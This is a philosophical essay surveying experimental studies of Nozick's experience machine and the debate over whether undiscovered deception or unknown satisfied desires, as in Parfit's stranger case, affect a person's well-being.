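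Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard's cases turn status quo bias in favour of the machine, which is now what the participants are used to, rather than removing the bias. If so, those who chose to leave did so despite the bias, and their choice is better evidence of a concern for reality than a refusal to enter in the original case. This evidence isn't decisive, because some may have been curious or hoped for something better outside, and many students answering more or less at random would also produce an even split.

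People may choose to stay in the machine for reasons other than inertia, since returning to reality would mean losing everyone they have ever known. Basil Smith raised this difficulty in 2011 and tried a similar case on a more varied group of people in two countries. Weijers reports that 71 per cent chose the machine when Smith stressed that they would have to start a new life in reality. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look stronger than it is, but he thinks some bias would remain.

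### Choosing for a stranger

To keep the bias from favouring either side, Weijers asked students to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, which will be equally long either way, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told students to assume that the machine always works and to ignore effects on other people, and asked what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself.

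The machine was favoured by 54.5 per cent, whereas 16 per cent had been willing to enter the original one. Rowland reports 82 students, but a note in Weijers's article gives 77. The lower number fits better, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5 per cent and no whole number of students out of 82 gives that percentage.

Removing the status quo explains only part of the change. Weijers measured the effect of each revision by comparing intermediate versions of the story. Support for the machine rose by 16 percentage points when he tidied up the original story but still asked students about their own lives, by another 12 when he asked about a stranger instead, and by another 12 when he divided the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change deals directly with the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. Weijers concludes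 from the near-even split that his version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, go further and reject the argument that reality matters to nearly everyone, on the grounds that changing the status quo greatly changes people's answers.

Weijers later looked more closely at relationships. He asked 140 people in the United States, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but nobody real. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent said they should accept. He gave another 101 people the same offer, but in their version all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever they chose. Of these, 68 per cent said they should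 accept. Both versions offered the simulated friends, so some people seem to have been unwilling to swap their real friends for better copies. But the second version also makes life outside the machine lonelier, which would give even someone who cares only about experience more reason to accept.

### Pills instead of a tank

In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared responses to the experience machine with responses to pills. In a short version of the original machine scenario, 71 per cent of participants refused. By contrast, 53 per cent accepted a pill that would produce pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent accepted one that would improve how well they functioned overall. Hindriks told the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) that they had wanted to see whether people would find the offer more acceptable if it kept them more in contact with reality. He thought the results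 fitted Nozick's intuitions quite well.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the experience pill poses a different choice. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so those who take it keep their contact with the world but give up feelings that suit their situation. If Ruth took it, she might be cheerful about a letter saying that Paul was ill, but she would still know what the letter said. The pill's higher acceptance could be explained by people minding false beliefs more than unsuitable feelings, or by their being used to pills and disliking the thought of electrodes. The comparison does not separate these explanations.

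### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland thinks Weijers's students may have valued reality and still sent Boris into the machine. They could have believed that reality is good for a person but that a large gain in pleasure matters more. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism" and finds support for it in De Brigard's results. If reality were all that mattered, the same share of people should leave the machine for prison as for Monaco, but 87 per cent stayed when the alternative was prison and 50 per cent when it was Monaco.

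Rowland therefore rewrote the story about Boris. In the new version, both lives would be equally long and happy, and half of Boris's best experiences so far had happened in reality. Rowland recruited 81 people online, and 73 of them said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

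Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. We would also expect people who did not care to split about evenly between the two answers. Critics raise a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. Boris gives up nothing for reality in this version, so even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case they are wrong. We can therefore learn from the 90 per cent majority which life people prefer when it requires no sacrifice, but little about how much pleasure they would give up for it. Weijers's version does require a sacrifice, and there people divide almost evenly.

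### Participants who reject the terms

Many people who refuse the machine have misunderstood or altered the scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 per cent of those who refused in Weijers's test of the original case disregarded some of its terms, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, 39 per cent of laypeople's refusals and 46 per cent of philosophers' refusals relied on misunderstandings or invented details, so training in philosophy did not help much.

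Someone who refuses to plug in for fear that the machine will break down may care only about their future experiences, so we should set such refusals aside. If we drop 34 per cent of the 66 refusals in Weijers's test, about 44 are left, against the 13 students who would plug in. That is still a clear majority. However, people do not always know why they chose something, and fear of a breakdown may have influenced some who gave other reasons.

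Some of Weijers's students said they had responsibilities to others, and one of Löhr's philosophers wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". These moral answers are mistakes in an argument about well-being, where the only question is what would be best for the person who plugs in. But they are relevant to what people value. Once in the tank, the philosopher would never notice any neglect of her family, and the machine could show her a contented husband and son. If she still refuses on their account, she cares about how they actually are.

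### How much the bias takes away

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates his case against Nozick and adds risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason why people might refuse to enter the machine. This strengthens his position, because entering is a risk even if the story promises that the machine works. He is right that refusing in the original case does not by itself show that someone values reality. He also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But those users know that the setting is virtual, and the people they meet are real. *Contact with reality* argues that being plugged into a machine does not settle how much contact with reality someone has, and that duties and relationships can matter in some simulated worlds too. A friendship in Second Life can be a real friendship, so people can enjoy it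 without being content with a false belief.

If bias could also explain why people refuse the machine, their refusal is weaker evidence that they care about reality, but it is not evidence that they don't. Suppose we think there is a 0.5 probability that a woman cares about reality for its own sake, and that otherwise she cares only about her experiences. If she would refuse the machine with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, her refusal should raise our probability that she cares about reality to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If bias would make her refuse with probability 0.7 even if she cared only about her experiences, her refusal should raise it only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 0.56. De Brigard's title therefore claims more than his results support.

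### What people value

Several of these studies are about well-being and do not directly show what people value. The question about Boris is what would be best for him, so a student could recommend the machine for him but refuse it herself. Studies of what people would choose are closer to the question of values. In those, most people refuse the original machine, and about half leave the reversed one if they have no reason to expect a bad life outside. Many people therefore probably hold some world-directed values but give them up to avoid something bad enough, as most of De Brigard's students did to avoid prison.

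Explaining why people care about reality need not cast doubt on whether they do. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein, whose argument Bramble discusses, holds that we have learned to want a connection with the real world because wanting it tends to make us happy. Roger Crisp suggests that caring about honesty and real achievement helped early humans survive and reproduce. Both use these explanations to cast doubt on the intuition that the machine would be bad for us. But if they are right, people do want to be connected with reality, and a desire that arose because it was useful can still be about the world. A parent's love for a child may have evolved because it helps pass on genes, but the parent still wants the child to be well.

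The machine is a poor test of a hope like Ruth's, however. If she plugged in, it could give her the experience of a reunion with Paul, while the real Paul went on being well or ill as before. Unless she could still do something for him, her concern for his welfare would give her no reason to refuse, and she could accept without caring any less about how he is. People who refuse mostly show what they want for their own lives, such as writing the novel themselves or having friends who exist. To test Ruth's concern for Paul, the offer would have to harm him, such as by cutting off the aid that reaches him while showing her that he was thriving. If she would accept the ordinary machine but not this one, her reason would have to be what happened to Paul.

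## A deceived person who never finds out

Martin has been married for forty years, has old friends, and runs a firm with a partner. In one version of his life, his wife is faithful, his friends are fond of him and his partner is honest. In the other, his wife has had a lover for thirty years, his friends mock him whenever he leaves the room, and his partner steals from the firm. The deceivers are so careful that Martin has exactly the same experiences in both versions. He dies at eighty, never having suspected anything.

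In *Death*, Nagel (1970) described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, while people who despise him are polite to his face. If what you don't know can't hurt you, this man has suffered no misfortune. In *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, Hawkins (2015) points out that Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is wrong about his spouse, his friends and his accomplishments all at once.

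People's reasons for refusing the experience machine, such as attachment to their present life or fear of a breakdown, do not apply to Martin, because nobody offers him a machine or asks him to give up the life he has. He also does nearly everything he thinks he is doing, such as going to work and bringing up his children, whereas a person in Nozick's machine only floats in a tank. The two versions differ in how other people feel about him and what they do when he isn't there.

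The comparison works only if the deception doesn't deprive Martin of anything he would have noticed. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) quotes James Griffin, who thought that a man could be worse off for being cheated out of an inheritance he never expected, even if he never knew. But a hedonist can agree, because the money would have bought pleasures that the man went without. So we have to suppose that Martin never missed a holiday or a good night's sleep because of the partner's thefts.

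Readers may also be reacting to how badly the others behave, rather than to how things go for Martin. We can test this by imagining that his wife has no lover but stopped loving him years ago, and hides it out of kindness. If his life still seems worse than the one in which she loves him, the others' bad behavior doesn't fully explain the reaction.

### Why discovering a betrayal hurts

Those who think that an unnoticed betrayal is harmless can still explain why betrayal is usually bad: people suffer when they learn of it. Nagel thinks this explanation runs in the wrong direction. In the revised text of his essay, he writes that the natural view is that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy "because it is bad to be betrayed". It is not that betrayal is bad because discovering it makes us unhappy. His argument can be set out in three steps:

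1. People suffer when they discover a betrayal, and it is reasonable for them to suffer.
2. It would not be reasonable unless the betrayal was already bad, apart from the suffering.
3. So betrayal is bad even for someone who never discovers it.

An injection is bad because it hurts, and the pain needs no justification. But the news that his wife has a lover would hurt Martin only because of what he took it to mean. A husband who did not care whether his wife was faithful could hear it calmly.

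If Martin learned of the affair, he would surely be upset partly about the future, because he could no longer trust his wife and might lose her. But he could also learn of it after her death, or an hour before his own, when there is little future left to worry about. If the news would still hurt him then, it must be partly because of what has already happened.

The argument is weaker at the third step, because something can be bad without being bad for the person who is upset by it. Suppose Ruth learned that her missing friend Paul had died in prison five years ago. Her grief would be reasonable because his death was bad for him, but it would not follow that she had been worse off for those five years. Nagel could reply that Martin, unlike Ruth, would be upset for himself. But people can reasonably resent what others do to them even when it does them no harm. For example, a woman might resent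 a burglar who once tried her door and found it locked. So Martin's distress would show that he cared about his wife's fidelity, and perhaps that she had wronged him, but not that the affair had been lowering his well-being all along.

Nagel has a broader reason for thinking that deception can harm someone who never finds out. He argues that many goods and evils are relations between a person and circumstances that may be far away from them. He thinks things can go well or badly for a person because they have hopes that may or may not come true, as well as because they can suffer and enjoy. As an example of a life that goes badly without feeling bad, he describes a man who cheerfully wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants.

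### When believing is enough

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit uses the wish not to be deceived to separate two theories of well-being. The Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about their own life, so the affair makes Martin worse off. Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about features of his life that he can detect by introspection, so his wish is met as long as he believes nobody is deceiving him.

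Heathwood defends what he calls subjective desire satisfactionism, which treats Martin in the second way. On this view, a person benefits whenever they want something for its own sake and believe at the same time that they have it. They are worse off whenever they want something and believe they do not have it. The size of each benefit or harm equals the strength of the desire, and a person's total well-being is the sum over their whole life.

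Suppose, for simplicity, that we count each of Martin's desires once, and that his desire for a faithful wife has a strength of 10, for real friends 6, and for an honest partner 4. On a theory that counts whether he believes his desires are satisfied, he scores 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 in both the loyal and the deceived versions of his life, because in both he believes he has all three. If he discovered only the affair, his score would fall to −10 + 6 + 4 = 0. On a theory that counts whether his desires are in fact satisfied, he would score 20 in the loyal version and −20 in the deceived one, whatever he believed.

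Heathwood thinks ordinary desire theories count too many things as good for a person. Kagan imagines someone so fond of prime numbers that he hopes the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, a simple desire theory implies that this makes his life better, which Kagan finds absurd. One remedy is to count only desires about the person's own life. Heathwood prefers to require awareness that the desire is satisfied, because he thinks many desires about other things matter too. In the simplest version of his theory, believing that the desire is satisfied is enough, even if the belief is false.

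However, the example of the atoms supports only half of this theory. It suggests that a satisfied desire does a person no good unless they believe it is satisfied. Martin's case is the reverse, because he has the belief but his desire is not satisfied. Heathwood needs his account of pleasure to show that Martin's belief benefits him. On this account, being pleased that something is so means wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. Al Gore was pleased for a time about winning the election, although he had not won. If being pleased is what makes a life go well, a false belief can make it go well just as a true one can. Heathwood concludes that the best form of hedonism and the best form of the desire theory are the same theory.

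The same account offers another explanation of why discovery hurts. Martin is pained because he wants his wife to be faithful and now believes that she is not. The pain depends on a desire he already had, much as Nagel said, but on this account Martin is no worse off until he finds out.

### Self-deception as a way to gain

If believing is enough, people could improve their lives by deceiving themselves. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester objects that Heathwood's theory makes it irrational to work hard for what you want whenever it would be easier to acquire a false belief that you have it. Suppose Martin suspects his wife of being unfaithful. He could spend a year trying to repair the marriage, or take a pill that would make him certain she is faithful. On Heathwood's theory, the pill would give him the full 10 points at once, whether or not she was faithful. Forrester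 calls this "ersatz well-being" and argues that when we try to improve our lives, we mainly aim to change the world, not our own beliefs.

The objection as stated relies on the further assumption that rational people aim at their own well-being. Heathwood's theory is about what benefits people, and Martin may want his wife to be faithful more than he wants his own well-being. He would then have good reason to refuse the pill even if it would benefit him.

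But the theory still implies that a friend who slipped the pill into his coffee would benefit him, at least if he never found out. That is hard to accept, particularly for those who liked the desire theory because it ties a person's good to getting what they want. Heathwood acknowledges that on his view something can be good for a person without satisfying any of their desires. He points out that the same is true of theories that count the desires people would have if they were better informed.

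Heathwood also accepts that the deceived Martin has a life high in well-being. In his view, we judge that life unfavourably because it scores badly on other scales, such as dignity, virtue or achievement. This explanation fits the firm, which has achieved less than Martin thinks. It fits the marriage less well, since his wife's affair does not make him any less virtuous, and it is unclear that it takes away his dignity if he behaves well throughout. Heathwood could add a scale for the quality of a person's relationships, but many people would say that good relationships are part of well-being.

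For readers who are not persuaded, Heathwood offers a revised version of the theory in which a belief is worth more if it is true. If false beliefs counted for half, Martin would score 10 if he were deceived and 20 if he were not. This revision gives up the claim that well-being depends only on a person's state of mind. In a later paper, *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, Heathwood defends an improved version of the theory as an account of happiness. Martin's case is not a problem for that account, because hardly anyone doubts that a deceived man can be happy.

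Forrester argues that neither having one's desires satisfied nor believing that they are is enough to make a person well off. He compares someone whose desires are all satisfied but who believes that none are with someone who believes that all their desires are satisfied when none are. The first is miserable every day, and the second is like a person in the experience machine. Forrester denies that either is well off, so he accepts the awareness requirement. On his account, awareness requires knowledge, not just true belief.

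### Whether a benefit must change the person

Kagan reaches a conclusion close to Heathwood's without relying on a theory of pleasure. His argument, from *The Limits of Well-Being* (1992), starts from the idea that a benefit has to be good for the person, and not merely be connected with them in some way. Hawkins sets it out as follows:

1. Positive changes in well-being are benefits.
2. A benefit must change the person's non-relational properties.
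3. A person is no more than a mind and a body.
4. Therefore, positive changes in well-being must be changes in the person's mind or body.

A non-relational property is one that a person has regardless of their relations to anything else. When a man's sister has a child on another continent, he becomes an uncle, but nothing in him changes. Nothing in Martin changes either when he becomes the husband of an unfaithful wife. The argument also applies to harms, so it implies that Martin must be equally well off whether or not his wife is unfaithful, because his mind and body are the same in both cases.

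Kagan's view differs from the claim that only experiences matter. He is inclined to think that people are partly their bodies, so an illness that Martin never noticed could in principle make him worse off, though an affair he never discovered could not.

In *Me and My Life* (1994), Kagan argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with the person's life going well. We could use this distinction to explain why Martin's case seems so troubling, by saying that he is just as well off in the deceived version but his life has gone worse, because a life includes a marriage and friendships as well as a mind and a body. Like Heathwood's separate scales, this explanation places the loss outside Martin's well-being. Nagel would object that a misfortune in Martin's life is a misfortune for Martin.

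Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Nagel thinks it is arbitrary to hold that only people's non-relational properties at particular times can be good or bad for them. He imagines an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented infant. The man does not mind his condition, but Nagel thinks he has suffered a terrible misfortune. Although the case shows that a misfortune need not feel like one, it does not refute Kagan, because the injury changes the man's mind and body.

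Hawkins thinks that how plausible the premise seems depends on which cases we have in mind. If Hawkins secretly grants a woman's wish and the woman will never learn of it, it sounds odd to say that the woman has benefited. But knowledge is a relation between a mind and the world, and it is less obvious that knowledge does people no good. Martin has the same beliefs about his marriage in both versions of his life, but they amount to knowledge only in the version where his spouse is loyal.

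### Is he unlucky or ignorant?

Martin is deceived, so he lacks the marriage he wants and does not know what his own life is like. Hawkins observes that we cannot tell from examples of this kind which of these two problems troubles us. She therefore separates three claims: that events affect a person's well-being whether or not the person knows about them, that events affect it only when the person knows about them, and that knowing the important facts of one's life is good in itself.

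The table assigns numbers to her claims and compares them with Heathwood's theory. The desire for fidelity has a strength of 10, as before, and knowing the truth about the marriage is worth 3.

| Martin's situation | Events count, known or not | Events count only if known | Knowledge is good in itself | Belief is enough (Heathwood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His wife is faithful and he knows it | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
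| She is faithful but he thinks she isn't | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| She is unfaithful but he thinks she is faithful | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| She is unfaithful and he knows it | −10 | −10 | 3 | −10 |

The first and third rows show the loyal and deceived versions of Martin's life. He is better off in the loyal version on all of Hawkins's claims, by 20, 10 and 3 points. So even if we are sure that the loyal life is better for him, we cannot conclude that an unnoticed affair harms him. If events count only when he knows about them, the affair does him no harm, but he misses the benefit of having a faithful wife and knowing that she is faithful.

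This second claim also fits what Nagel says about discovery. Hawkins gives the example of running a marathon. If she runs one and knows it, the value seems to lie in having run it, and her knowledge only allows that to benefit her. In the same way, once Martin knew of the affair, the affair itself would be bad for him. His distress would then be a response to something bad, even though the affair had not harmed him before he knew.

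Awkwardly, the claim makes it seem kinder for a friend who knows about the affair to say nothing, since telling Martin would take him from 0 to −10. Hawkins replies that if knowledge is also good in itself, the news is both good and bad for him. With the numbers above, he would go from 0 to −7. She doesn't think this always favours or always counts against telling people the truth. She discusses a mother, Asta, who wants to know how her son died in a war and learns that he suffered terribly. If the knowledge permanently destroys Asta's peace of mind, Hawkins doubts that it benefits her, even though she wanted it.

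Hawkins remains undecided between the first two claims but finds the third plausible. But she disagrees with Forrester about luck. Suppose Martin's wife is faithful, and he believes this because of a report that a detective made up without ever following her. Forrester thinks Martin does not benefit from her fidelity, because he does not know she is faithful, even though he believes it. Hawkins thinks a true belief is as good for him as knowledge, since what matters is that he has an accurate picture of his life.

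### What the husband wants

These philosophers disagree about what benefits Martin, but they can all accept that he wants his wife to be faithful, not merely to believe that she is. Heathwood's theory depends on a desire of this kind, because his definition starts with a person wanting something to be the case and then adds the belief that it is. Kagan's argument limits only what can benefit people, so it is compatible with Martin wanting his wife to be faithful.

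Martin probably also wants to know the truth. Hawkins suggests that part of caring about something is wanting to know how it is doing, though a person may also dread finding out. But wanting to know the truth is different from wanting to believe that all is well. Since Martin doesn't know about the affair, his wish to know the truth is unmet, even though he still believes that all is well, as he wants to.

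We could ask Martin before his wedding which of the two lives he would rather have, given that both will feel exactly the same to him. If he cared only about what he would believe, he would have no reason to prefer either. If he chose the life with the faithful wife, that would be evidence that he cares whether she is actually faithful, and not only whether he believes she is.

His reaction to finding out would be evidence too. Suppose somebody tells him about the affair when he is seventy-nine. He might wish he had never heard, because he misses his peace of mind. But if he had only wanted to believe that his wife was faithful, he would have nothing to regret about the earlier years, when he believed it completely. A man in his position is more likely to ask how long the affair has been going on, and to find thirty years worse than one, even though he was content the whole time.

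## A stranger's recovery that one never hears of

Martin wanted his wife to be faithful and never learned that she wasn't. In Derek Parfit's example, Parfit meets a sick stranger once and wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never finds out. Unlike Martin's desire, which was about his own marriage, this one is about someone else, and it is satisfied.

Philosophers usually set the meeting with the stranger on a train. Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that the train comes from an earlier passage of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). There, Parfit uses the stranger to illustrate wanting something whether or not one will still want it later. Someone who wants a sandwich usually wants it only if he will still be hungry when it arrives. But Parfit's sympathy has no such condition, so he wants things to go well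 for the stranger even if he later forgets the meeting.

### The theory that counts every desire

Parfit used the case against the unrestricted desire theory, on which satisfying any desire makes a person's life go better. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends the theory and states it in three parts:

1. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad.
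2. The size of the benefit or harm equals the strength of the desire.
3. The value of a life for the person who lives it is the sum of these benefits and harms.

Suppose Parfit's desire has a strength of 5. His life is then better by 5 points if the stranger recovers and worse by 5 if the stranger dies. Parfit found this result implausible and rejected the theory.

Everyone agrees that the theory has this implication, but they disagree about whether the implication is false. James Griffin thought the theory's breadth was both its attraction and its flaw. The theory can explain why Martin is badly off, because his desires are about what his wife and friends actually do, not only about what he experiences. But people also have desires about strangers and distant events, and the theory has to count those too.

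Limiting the theory to well-informed desires does not solve the problem. Murphy noted in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999) that defenders of desire theories generally agree that the desires that matter are those a person would have in other conditions, not the person's actual ones. But Parfit could know everything relevant about the stranger and still want the recovery. Griffin himself made this point with the example of a stranger on a train whose ambitions one hopes will succeed.

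### Counting only desires about one's own life

Restricted desire theories count only some of a person's desires. Parfit's Success Theory excludes his desire that the stranger recover because it is not about his own life. Mark Overvold, who wanted a theory that allowed for self-sacrifice, had proposed a more precise test. A desire counts only if the person must exist at a given time for its object to occur at that time. The stranger could recover whether or not Parfit existed, so the desire also fails Overvold's test.

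Heathwood objects that both restrictions leave out too much. A football team can win without a particular fan, and the victory is not an event in her life the way her wedding is. Yet supporting the team may matter to her as much as many things about her own life, and the victory seems good for her. A hedonist would count her pleasure in it, so Heathwood thinks a desire theorist should count the satisfied desire.

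The restrictions may also exclude too few desires. Lukas imagines that Parfit wants to live in a world where the stranger is cured. This desire is about his own life and cannot come true unless he exists, so it seems to pass both tests. But anyone who thought the recovery did not benefit Parfit is unlikely to change their mind because he phrased his wish differently. A defender of the restrictions could call the rephrasing a verbal trick, but would then have to explain what makes a desire genuinely about one's own life.

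It can be hard to tell whether a desire is about other people or about oneself. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, discusses Parfit's example of an exile who is cut off from news of their children and strongly wants them to live good lives. The desire seems to be about the children if we describe it as wanting them to flourish, and about the exile if we describe it as wanting to have been a good parent, but many parents would not separate the two.

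In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester tests the restriction with a desire that is clearly about the person's own life. An author in a repressive country spends years on a book and wants nothing more than for people in his field to read it. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad and publishes it there, and readers admire it, but the author never hears of its success. Forrester thinks that the author does not benefit, and that anyone who denies that Parfit benefits should agree. The restriction treats the two men differently, but Forrester concludes that neither benefits because neither knows he got what he wanted.

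Readers may not share his judgement about the author. Lukas borrows a contrasting case from Joel Feinberg, in which a woman named Judy spends thirty years building an institution. It collapses in disgrace a month before her death, and her friends hide this from her. Many people would say the collapse made her life worse. If so, it is hard to see why an unnoticed success could not make the author's life better. Someone who thinks the author gained and Parfit did not has a reason to keep the restriction. Forrester accepts that intuitions alone cannot settle the matter.

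Griffin tried to distinguish desires whose fulfilment benefits us from those whose fulfilment does not by how large a part they play in our lives. He wanted the stranger on the train to succeed, but his children's prosperity was one of his central aims, and the success of his own life depended on it. Lukas replies with a story in which curing the stranger becomes Parfit's central aim. Parfit offers some encouraging words and dies soon afterwards. Years later the stranger remembers them, starts taking the medicine, and recovers. Lukas sees no reason why this recovery should benefit Parfit if the original one did not. Others may well disagree, because Parfit has now helped to save someone's life.

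### Wanting something for one's own sake

More recently, Barrett (2025) proposed in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that getting what we want benefits us only if we want it for our own sake. In Barrett's example, a father who wants his daughter to win an award may want it for her sake or for his own, though the object of his desire is the same either way. Parfit wants the cure for the stranger's sake, so it does not benefit him. A fan may want her team to win for her own sake, in which case the victory benefits her.

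This raises the question of what it means to want something for one's own sake. If it means wanting something because it would be good for oneself, the theory's definition of a person's good is circular. Barrett answers that being for someone's sake is a basic feature of desires, much as their strength may be, and that we need it to describe ordinary differences in motive, such as whether someone wants a friend's child to survive for the child's sake or for the friend's.

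Barrett also gives a reason to doubt that Parfit's ignorance is what matters. Suppose Parfit still wants the stranger to recover years later, and someone tells him when it happens. Barrett thinks satisfying the desire still does not make him better off. Forrester thinks it does, and points to the relief Parfit would feel. However, a hedonist would also count the relief as a benefit, so it does not show that the recovery itself is good for Parfit. To separate the two, we would have to imagine Parfit hearing the news and feeling nothing, and then it is much less obvious that he benefits.

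### Requiring belief

If Parfit's ignorance is why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit him, a desire theorist could say that he benefits only if he believes the stranger has recovered. On Heathwood's theory, a false belief would benefit him as much as a true one, but a theorist can instead require both that the desire be satisfied and that the person believe it is.

As with Martin, Forrester thinks that a true belief is not enough. Most people have satisfied desires they do not know about. If true belief were enough, they could become better off by convincing themselves that all their desires were satisfied, because some of those beliefs would happen to be true. Forrester holds that Parfit's belief has to be connected to the recovery in a way that makes the belief knowledge, for example through a truthful letter from the stranger's doctor.

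### Requiring awareness

The awareness requirement is even stricter. Forrester defines awareness as conscious knowledge. To benefit, Parfit must be aware that the stranger has recovered and that he himself wants this, and he must connect the two. The second condition is easy to meet, since people usually know what they want. Because nobody can be aware of something false, the requirement also guarantees that the desire is satisfied.

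Forrester supports the awareness requirement with the example of twins, Ann and Beth, who have exactly the same desires. Both want the town to refurbish its park, and the work is under way, but only Ann is aware of it. Forrester judges that Ann is better off and argues that only an awareness requirement can explain why. But this does not follow. Ann may be better off because she enjoys the news, an explanation a hedonist would accept. Or awareness may add to the benefit of a satisfied desire, in which case Ann would gain more than Beth even if Beth gained something.

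Forrester describes an extreme case, a miserable person whose desires are all satisfied but who believes that none are. If awareness did not matter, this person would be perfectly well off. But such a person may be impossible, because few people want to be miserable, and someone who wants to be cheerful and is not has at least one frustrated desire. A desire theorist can therefore explain much of what is wrong with this life without claiming that satisfying a desire benefits people only if they are aware of it.

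In another argument, Forrester imagines someone offering a dollar to anyone who will forget that all their desires are satisfied. If satisfied desires benefit people even when they don't know about them, it seems that people should take the dollar. Hardly anyone would, but they have other reasons to refuse. The knowledge is pleasant, it helps them plan, and they may want to have it for its own sake.

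The awareness requirement also has a drawback, which Yu (2022) illustrates in *Hidden Desires* with two businessmen. Both want love and respect, and both suspend judgement about whether they have them. One is loved and respected, while the people around the other only pretend to love and respect him. Yu thinks the first man has the better life, but the requirement cannot explain why, because neither man is aware of having what he wants.

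Parfit's case has the same structure. The stranger recovers in one world and dies in the other, and Parfit has no idea which has happened. Many people think that what actually happens affects the businessmen's well-being but not Parfit's, although all of them are equally ignorant, so ignorance alone cannot explain these judgements. They fit better with the view that only desires about one's own life, or for one's own sake, count towards well-being, since the businessmen presumably want love for themselves.

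### A hidden desire to know

Yu keeps the unrestricted theory and argues that readers have overlooked one of Parfit's desires. Drawing on Hawkins's point about caring and wanting to know, he says that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it. Parfit presumably wants to know whether the stranger has recovered, and this desire is frustrated.

Suppose someone's desire for a stranger to recover has a strength of 5, and his desire to know about it has a strength of 3. If the stranger recovers and he never hears of it, he gains 5 points and loses 3, for a net benefit of 2. More typically, he would hear the news and gain 5 + 3 = 8. Yu suggests that people mistake the small net benefit for no benefit at all.

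The table compares this account with three simpler theories, which leave the desire to know out of the calculation. The awareness column assumes that harms require awareness too.

| What happens | Every desire counts | Only desires about one's own life count | Only with awareness | Desire to know included (Yu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers and Parfit hears | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
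| The stranger recovers and he never hears | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The stranger dies and Parfit hears | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 + 3 = −2 |
| The stranger dies and he never hears | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 − 3 = −8 |

The last two columns give news different values. If awareness is required, good news benefits Parfit by 5 points and bad news harms him by 5, so he would be better off avoiding bad news. If he wants to know, any true news, good or bad, is worth 6 points more than silence. The second result fits people who would rather know the worst. It also explains why Ann is better off than Beth, since the twins have the same desires, but Ann's desire to know about the park is satisfied and Beth's is frustrated.

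An objector might say that Parfit's desire to know is frustrated as soon as he has it, long before the stranger recovers. The 3-point loss would then come too early to reduce the 5-point gain from the recovery. Yu replies that Parfit wants to know only if there is something to know, and that there is not yet a fact about whether the stranger will recover. If this reply fails, the recovery raises Parfit's score by 5 instead of 2. People might still overlook a gain of 5, since it is less than the usual 8, but the explanation would be weaker.

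### Two ignorant travellers

Forrester objects that the desire to know cannot explain away comparisons between people who are equally ignorant. His own example is a wish about the number of atoms in the universe, but the argument applies equally to the stranger. Suppose two duplicates of Parfit each want a stranger to recover and never hear what happened. One stranger recovers and the other dies. If the desire for recovery has strength 1 and the desire to know has strength 10, the duplicate whose stranger recovers scores 1 − 10 = −9 and the other scores −1 − 10 = −11, which are close enough to confuse. If we swap the strengths, the scores are 10 − 1 = 9 and −10 − 1 = −11, and the difference is plain.

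If s is the strength of the desire for recovery and k that of the desire to know, the difference between the duplicates is:

(s − k) − (−s − k) = 2s

The desire to know lowers both duplicates' scores equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. However strong that desire is, the duplicate whose stranger recovered is better off than the other by twice the strength of his desire for the recovery. Pointing out a second frustrated desire won't satisfy anyone who finds it implausible that he is better off at all.

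Forrester adds that the desire to know is usually much weaker than the desire for the stranger to recover. We can check this by asking whether Parfit would rather the stranger recover without his hearing of it, or die and have him hear. If his preferences follow the strengths of his desires, he will choose the recovery whenever s − k is greater than −s + k, which is whenever s is greater than k. A sympathetic person would surely choose the recovery. Since s − k is then positive, Yu has to accept that anyone with this preference benefits on balance from a recovery they never hear of, and that those who care far more about the recovery than about hearing of it benefit a great deal.

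Yu concedes this last point. Someone may care intensely about the people who will live centuries from now but have little desire to know how they will fare. In such cases the theory implies a large benefit that few readers will believe in.

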